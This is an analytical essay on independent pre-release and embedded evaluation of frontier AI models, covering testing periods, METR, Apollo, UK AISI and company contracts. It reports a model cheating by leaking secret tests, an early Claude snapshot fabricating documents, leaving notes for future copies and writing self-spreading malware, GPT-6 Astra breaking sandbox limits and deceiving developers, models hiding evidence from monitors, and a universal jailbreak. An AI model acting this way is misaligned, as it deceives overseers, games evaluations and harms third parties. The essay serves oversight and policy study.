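The next table lists published access periods. Most of the dates come from miclchen's compilation. The figures for Gemini and Grok come from the two Future of Life Institute surveys, and those for the two September 2026 models come from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
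| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Unnamed | More than three and up to five weeks |
| Grok-4 | 2025 | Unnamed | More than five weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
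| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | Unspecified | More than two and up to three weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Some give the time a tester had access and others the time it spent working, and the companies' survey answers cover only the tester with the longest access. For instance, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI says another tester had between two and three weeks. Many models are missing because nobody published a figure, and their testing periods could be longer or shorter than those listed.

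With that caution, there is no sign that testers are getting more time as models become more capable. METR is the only named tester that may have had the 20 business days the EU's code of practice suggests, when it tested GPT-5. It received the model exactly four weeks before the launch, but it spent three of those weeks on the evaluation, and it isn't clear whether its access lasted until release day.

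A short testing period can leave an evaluator without enough time to assess a model. Apollo Research received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, with the launch due on 5 February. Apollo concluded that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule. Both organisations deserve some credit, since Apollo could have produced some numbers and Anthropic could have left out the refusal. But the episode also shows that an evaluator can't delay a launch by saying it needs more time.

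### METR and the model that cheated

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete in 50% of attempts. METR gives the model software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate at different task lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

METR's testing of GPT-5.6 Sol went badly wrong because the model cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software.

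METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but it also removed all the data for several of the longest tasks.

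METR considered none of these estimates robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting those attempts as successes gives the model credit for finding bugs in the test. METR also noted that its own prompts and the wording of its tasks could affect how often a model cheats.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The finding therefore gave OpenAI no reason to withhold the model. METR based its judgement on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement is reasonable, but it is not an independent measurement.

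METR's later assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied even more heavily on the developer. Its main evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran three tests of its own. In one, a contest to train a small language model quickly, Mythos 5.1 did much better than public Claude models. In the other two, which required more judgement, it remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic had reached much the same view, mainly from using the model in its daily work, and went ahead with the release.

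This approach has some merit, because ten business days isn't long enough to repeat 212 benchmarks, and an experienced outsider can spot a weak argument without rerunning every experiment. But METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also used one source of information it could not disclose, so readers can't fully retrace its reasoning.

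### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

The clearest case of an evaluator advising against a release dates from spring 2025. Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and Apollo tested it in scenarios where deceiving people would help it pursue a goal from its instructions. According to Anthropic's system card of May 2025, the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot publicly or internally.

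Anthropic released a later version of Claude Opus 4 that month. It attributed most of the behaviour to the earlier snapshot's excessive compliance with harmful instructions, which arose partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training data. It restored the data and reported that the final model was much improved.

It is unclear whether Apollo's warning changed the release. Anthropic never released the version Apollo warned about to the public, so in one sense it followed the advice. However, Anthropic wrote that it had already seen similar problems in its own tests, and it might well have fixed them anyway. Apollo's report certainly drew public attention to the problems. Without it, Anthropic could have described an early bug in a sentence, and few people would have learned how that version behaved.

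### UK AISI and the safeguards of GPT-5.5

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards as well as its hacking ability. For the safeguard tests, OpenAI gave the institute unusually deep access, including to prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the monitoring models' chains of thought. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests.

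OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its other outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. It released the model in April 2026, although UK AISI, which had found the problem, had been unable to properly test whether the final configuration fixed it.

This is the clearest case here of an outside finding improving a product, because OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. But OpenAI launched the model before the same testers could check the fix. Other outsiders did test it, and OpenAI has further protections, such as banning suspicious accounts, so *Transformer* is slightly unfair in arguing that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Still, OpenAI chose those outsiders and reported their results itself. *Transformer*'s broader point that a company has no obligation to listen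 to what evaluators find is harder to dispute.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each company turned off some of the safeguards around its models for the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 about as well aligned as its own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users with dangerous projects such as making drugs or weapons. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

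The exercise could not affect any release, because all of these models were already on sale. It was still useful, because a rival laboratory has the staff, computing power and ready-made tests that many evaluators lack, and no commercial reason to be lenient. However, competition does give it a reason to be harsh, and both companies would worry about showing each other an unreleased model. Cross-testing therefore works better as a check on tests and public models than as a substitute for an independent evaluator before launch.

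### The tested model and the released model

Outside testers often work on a version that the public never uses. If they find a problem early, the company still has time to retrain the model, as the Claude Opus 4 case shows. Testers who get only the final version can examine the model the public will use, but by then it is too late to change much.

Differences between the tested and released versions can distort results in either direction. The snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo tested behaved worse than the released model, according to Anthropic, so Apollo's results alone would have made the product look more dangerous than it was. ARC tested early versions of GPT-4 that were weaker than the released model, so its results could have made the product look safer than it was. With GPT-5.5, the crucial change was in the safeguards around the model, which a company can alter without changing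 the model's weights.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version that went through their final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said yes. Google DeepMind said that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests, and admitted that it had not mentioned them in the model card. OpenAI's answer is unknown because the institute's index prints Google's reply in its place, evidently by mistake. The question covered only the companies' own evaluations, so a company could truthfully answer yes even if every outside tester had examined an earlier checkpoint.

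System cards have become somewhat clearer about which model version testers received. METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the version of GPT-6 Astra that Apollo tested as "near-final" and representative, though readers cannot verify that it was representative. Testers could do their main work on an early checkpoint and then, with little extra effort, repeat a small part of it on the release version to see whether the results still hold. UK AISI would have needed a check like this for GPT-5.5.

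### When a model recognises the test

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and this limit is harder to fix. Evaluators usually look for signs of awareness in the chain of thought, such as a remark that a scenario looks artificial, but this method misses any awareness that doesn't appear there.

Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra show the problem. In one of its six test environments, the model labelled data for a simulated study of AI welfare, and Apollo checked whether it falsified any labels. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in only 17 of 10,000. Yet Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 had done so in 27.7% at the same second-highest setting. (Apollo couldn't make the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had never had access to that model's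 chain of thought.)

Apollo did not conclude that the fall from 36% to 0.17% was a dramatic improvement. It told OpenAI that, given the high rate of evaluation awareness and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More runs would not have helped, because a sample of 10,000 already measures very precisely how a model behaves in that test, but not how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

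Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. After models attacked real open-source projects during tests earlier in 2026, UK AISI built a simulation of the same situation for Astra. Astra faced a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The network was fake, and other AI models played the outside world. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went beyond the limits of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it went beyond the limits in 2 of 500 runs.

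Astra's outputs often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified its environment as simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI was cautious about discounting the runs for this reason, because in the earlier incidents models from other companies had also described their surroundings as simulated when they were real. At the time of the release, UK AISI was still running experiments to measure how much this belief affected Astra's actions.

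The system card doesn't report that OpenAI changed or delayed the release because of either set of results. A change or delay would have been hard to justify on Apollo's numbers, which Apollo itself considered uninformative. UK AISI's results were more worrying, but the great majority of the attacks disappeared when the instructions were clearer.

OpenAI has tried to address the problem with more realistic tests. It took 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had Astra produce a new last step. Another model simulated the responses of any tools Astra used. Astra verbalised awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far below the rates that Apollo saw, though the rate in the original conversations was only 0.76%. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6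 Sol. The improvement remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which either model had shown awareness.

This is better evidence than a made-up scenario, although it covers only ordinary coding work at one company and relies on a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the test, because it requires a large stock of the company's private conversations.

METR had pointed out this limit a few months earlier, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to deceive, to get round restrictions, or to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because the misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch, and the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it could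 have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI reports about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, but also reports that Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. Astra may be better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or it may just reveal less of its misbehavior. METR thinks testers can't tell which explanation is right from a traditional pre-release evaluation, however many days they get, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

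## Evaluators who work inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine one model at a time and had to finish before it launched. In 2026, METR, Apollo Research and a few others began to examine whole companies. They wanted to know which models the staff were already using, what those models could do on the company's computers, and whether anybody would notice if one misbehaved. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who does this from within the company, with access close to an employee's.

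The main reason for the change is that companies use their models internally, often long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model in internal use might also tamper with the training of its successor.

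Some of the risk comes from the company's procedures. A misbehaving model is more dangerous if the company's monitors don't cover every place it runs, or if staff ignore the alarms. An outsider can't check for either problem by sending prompts through an API.

These ideas predate 2026. METR's *Updates* page lists a January 2025 post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The companies gave evaluators access in stages, and Anthropic began by sharing documents.

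### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the reports. Its first review, in October 2025, covered a pilot report on sabotage by Claude models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The reviewers still had to assume that many of the answers were honest, and their methods would not have stopped a company determined to mislead them.

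The next review, in March 2026, covered a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic sent METR two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR reviewed both, explained how its reviews differed, and told readers to rely on the first review because it covered the report as METR had originally received it. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise fix weak passages after hearing the criticism and publish only the reviewer's approval of the final text.

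METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it was less satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic's alignment tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened their results. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence would not have been available to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

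A second review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how people used the model, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own evaluations.

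The reviews therefore found real errors, and METR was willing to publish them. But a reviewer mostly assesses the argument the company has chosen to make. The reviews became more useful once METR had other information to compare with the report. It reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report during a much deeper investigation of the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

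### The Frontier Risk Report

METR also wanted to put its own questions to several companies at once. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for regular assessments of whether the industry as a whole posed a serious near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought. Each also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR combined this with its own tests and a separate exercise at Anthropic. In that exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks probing the company's monitoring of its internal agents and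 found several new weaknesses.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft, but METR did not need their approval to publish. This was an improvement on earlier deals that had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval.

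METR openly acknowledged the concessions it made in exchange. A company could leave the pilot without any announcement until it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

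These concessions were reasonable for a first attempt, since participation was voluntary. The most troubling one allowed companies to withdraw silently. A company that disliked its private report could have dropped out of the public one, so readers were least likely to see the worst results.

### The inquiry into the Claude incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the attacks by Claude models on real organisations. In July METR had outlined which questions such an outside investigation should answer, what access it might need and how the investigators should share their findings.

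METR would have to repeat Anthropic's experiments with edited transcripts to check the company's revised explanation properly, and that would require much more than a copy of the original logs. METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no findings from the inquiry.

### The promises of September 2026

The incidents also pushed the companies towards a standing arrangement. That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges, 2026). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,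 promised the same on 12 September.

Companies made a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do that without letting outsiders work in its offices or run its models.

Anthropic's first partner under its new commitment was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work will include attempts to make models misbehave, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026)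 reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it would prefer pooled or government funding.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including Accenture and SecureBio, have less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

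METR published its first large report on the company three weeks later. The work had begun on 12 August, before Amodei's pledge, so the report shows the transition to the new arrangement better than the arrangement itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and reports that Anthropic provided free use of its models but no other payment. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staffing figures, staff surveys, computing power used for training, and the performance of unreleased models. But its access to internal systems and unreleased models was still limited, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

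METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Both figures are very uncertain, and the first ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Both describe how the company works, so METR could not have produced them by testing a single model.

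But outsiders can't check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and include a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different view.

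Anthropic's stated reason is that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This is believable, because competitors would want evidence of how a company speeds up its research. For the same reason, a rule against revealing trade secrets can remove most of the evidence from a report on this subject, even if the rule looks narrow.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that keeping secrets from competitors was no reason to withhold them from a committee that would treat them as confidential, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

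### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the four organisations in the programme: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each gets the material OpenAI considers necessary for its assignment, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data or conversations with staff.

Apollo Research will investigate the broadest question, which is whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six staff will spend four months studying whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them.

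METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. They have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. In an earlier assessment, which METR published in October, one employee from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research tested the monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.

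Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent information about OpenAI.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee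 will also receive the unredacted report.

The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Four questions about whether models subvert controls | Quality of internal alignment tests |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
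| What the company may redact | Narrow categories of confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits on publication | No company veto | Employees' remarks need confirmation | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator explain the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

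The limit on internal-only models is the strangest of these terms. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but can publish results only about models that OpenAI has released. Evaluators moved inside largely because release tests miss the models that companies use internally, yet the public will learn nothing about those models under this arrangement. The board committee will learn about them, which is better than nothing, but it is part of the organisation under examination.

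Apollo also has an awkward rule on conversations. It cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule keeps gossip and honest mistakes out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI hold back an inconvenient remark that Apollo cannot verify. Apollo is then allowed to tell readers that the company declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

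OpenAI also has more control over timing. It can ask assessors to delay publication, and its principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit but is harder to justify for a finding that a company's tests are poor. METR published its November report a week after finishing its work at Anthropic.

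OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire automatically, so the company could drop a critical evaluator by not inviting it back. To do the same, Anthropic would have to withdraw access that it had publicly described as ongoing, which would be more embarrassing. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

Critics soon said the access fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR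 that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's, which more or less settles whether OpenAI has kept the promise so far. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI cited the White House Accord as the reason for the programme and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them and the evaluators are credible.

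*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Several of its co-authors also worked on the three Access Levels. The Anthropic arrangement could meet the first two recommendations if METR keeps publishing. A six-week pilot is too short to meet them, although Transluce has the clearest route for complaints.

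Among the other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. METR does not list xAI as a partner. A pilot gives METR a view of a company over a few weeks, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Amodei's essay cites banking as a precedent because some supervisors work alongside the staff of the bank they supervise. Anthropic likewise compares METR's team to resident bank examiners.

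Like a resident bank examiner, METR's team at Anthropic can stay long enough to learn how the institution operates, see records that the public can't, and look at its controls as well as its individual products. In both jobs, people who spend years in one institution may come to see things its way. Bank supervisors rotate their examiners partly for this reason.

Federal bank examiners in the United States have legal backing that METR lacks. They work for public agencies with a statutory right to inspect a bank's records and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. If an agency finds an unsafe practice, it can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove the executives responsible. When METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, it could only report this. A draft bill in Congress proposes placing government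 staff with legal powers inside AI companies, which would be closer to bank examination.

A month before Anthropic announced the METR arrangement, Gyges concluded from this that METR could not be a meaningful check. He argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that any authority it had would last only as long as Anthropic wished. He is right that METR's authority depends on Anthropic, but its reports can still embarrass the company or alert a legislature. Byrne's committee, for example, is asking questions because METR published its findings.

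METR can publish more of its findings than bank examiners can, since their reports on individual banks are mostly confidential. But those reports still go to a government agency that can act on the full evidence. No such agency receives the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, and a parliamentary committee that wanted it had to ask Anthropic.

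## Contracts, payment, publication and legal protection

The independence of a test depends on its terms as well as on the tester. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not need Anthropic's approval to publish its report on that company a few months later, in November 2026.

The most important terms cover who selects the tester, who pays, who sets the scope (the questions, model versions, time and computing power), who controls publication, and who can end the access. A tester can be independent of the company on one of these points and completely dependent on it on another. The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation is a good example, because METR opened its report with a note about its own independence.

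### Who selects the tester

OpenAI chose METR as an evaluator. METR could decline, as it had with GPT-5.5, but it could not require OpenAI to let it test the model. Even if every evaluator is honest, a company that knows the field can guess whose methods are likely to find problems when it chooses among them. The company can also choose who checks a fix. UK AISI found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but OpenAI relied on other testers to confirm that the launch version blocked it.

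Companies also choose evaluators from a small pool. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. It finds that some people sit on more than one member's board, and that members receive a lot of money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many donors worry about AI catastrophes. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

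Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have little reason to want lenient tests, so the funding is probably less of a problem than the friendships. But evaluators with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same dangers, so a company that invites three of them gets less variety than it would from three with different backgrounds.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers all its outside testers money, API credits or both, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some testers decline the compensation. METR relies mainly on donations, has a small contract with the European AI Office, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models.

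METR has also become stricter about gifts from individuals. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder described an earlier policy under which METR could accept donations from laboratory staff who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as the money made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs.

Other evaluators think developers should pay. Apollo Research says in *Our norms* that it generally asks for fair market value. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research and tests models, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies so that it doesn't subsidise them. This is reasonable, because when METR tests a model for free, charitable donors cover part of the cost of a very rich company's safety work.

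| Evaluator | What it takes from developers | Limits it sets |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Free use of models, no money | No donations from employees of frontier companies |
| Apollo Research | Fair market value for its work | No pay that depends on results, no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and no staff with a financial interest on the evaluation |
| FAR.AI | Market rates where practical | No more than 10% of annual revenue from for-profit developers |

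Banning pay that depends on results prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an evaluator that relies on fees still needs repeat business from its clients. FAR.AI's cap addresses that dependence more directly. An organisation that gets at most a tenth of its income from developers would keep at least 90% of it if one of them left. Free credits can also be worth a lot of money, and METR had $600,000 worth stolen.

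Undisclosed payment is worse than either. In January 2025, Epoch AI, which builds tests of AI ability, admitted that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing this until OpenAI announced o3, which had a record score on the test. Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists its engagements with companies alongside its donors. Its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it $22.7 million in October 2026.

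### Who sets the scope

METR largely controlled what it tested in GPT-5.6 Sol. It used its own tasks and chose to focus on the model's abilities rather than its alignment, because it thinks the risk of losing control of current models is limited more by their abilities than by their alignment. But OpenAI decided which versions METR received, and it supplied the benchmark scores that METR used instead when the model's cheating made the measurements unreliable.

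Companies can also influence how outsiders run their tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators who measure its models' abilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This is good advice, since a model can look weaker than it is when the software around it is too simple. OpenAI also wants evaluators to report the budget for each test. It cites a UK AISI hacking exercise in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with performance still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator with a tight usage cap may therefore underestimate what a well-funded criminal could do with the model.

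It is more questionable for a company to supply the test questions. UK AISI tested its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 on malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had provided. Such a test can show whether the safeguards block requests OpenAI already considers dangerous, but not whether OpenAI overlooked others. This limitation mattered little here because the jailbreak worked. If the safeguards had held, readers would have had reason to ask what was missing from the list.

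The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information necessary. This protects trade secrets, but the company decides what is necessary, and assessors can't easily ask for a document they don't know exists.

### Who controls publication

METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. The review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

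The footnote is good evidence that OpenAI did not censor this report. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if METR had found something alarming, when an informal understanding would be harder to keep. It also doesn't rule out that an evaluator might soften a draft before the company sees it.

METR considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks, and it supports trying out methods of outside evaluation before adding the friction of formal oversight. Both points are fair, but the communications team's role in checking reports is harder to justify, because lawyers and engineers can find leaked secrets without its help.

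OpenAI describes its review more broadly than METR does, saying it approves publications to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reviewing for accuracy lets a company correct mistakes, such as the wrong model version, but it can also cover a dispute about whether a model deceived someone or just got confused. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published give it a still broader power of review. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research and publication if they first submit it to OpenAI and get written approval, and the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse. The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to keep to confidentiality agreements and lists independence of judgement as a feature of effective assessments, but it has no rule on who approves publication and leaves protocols for sharing findings to future work.

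OpenAI's contracts treat the outputs of "non-public models" as confidential information, meaning any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the proposed date of publication. Results from a released version fall outside this definition. Helpful-only versions and early checkpoints are never released, so their outputs remain confidential. Testers therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish results from these versions, which reveal the most about what a model can do.

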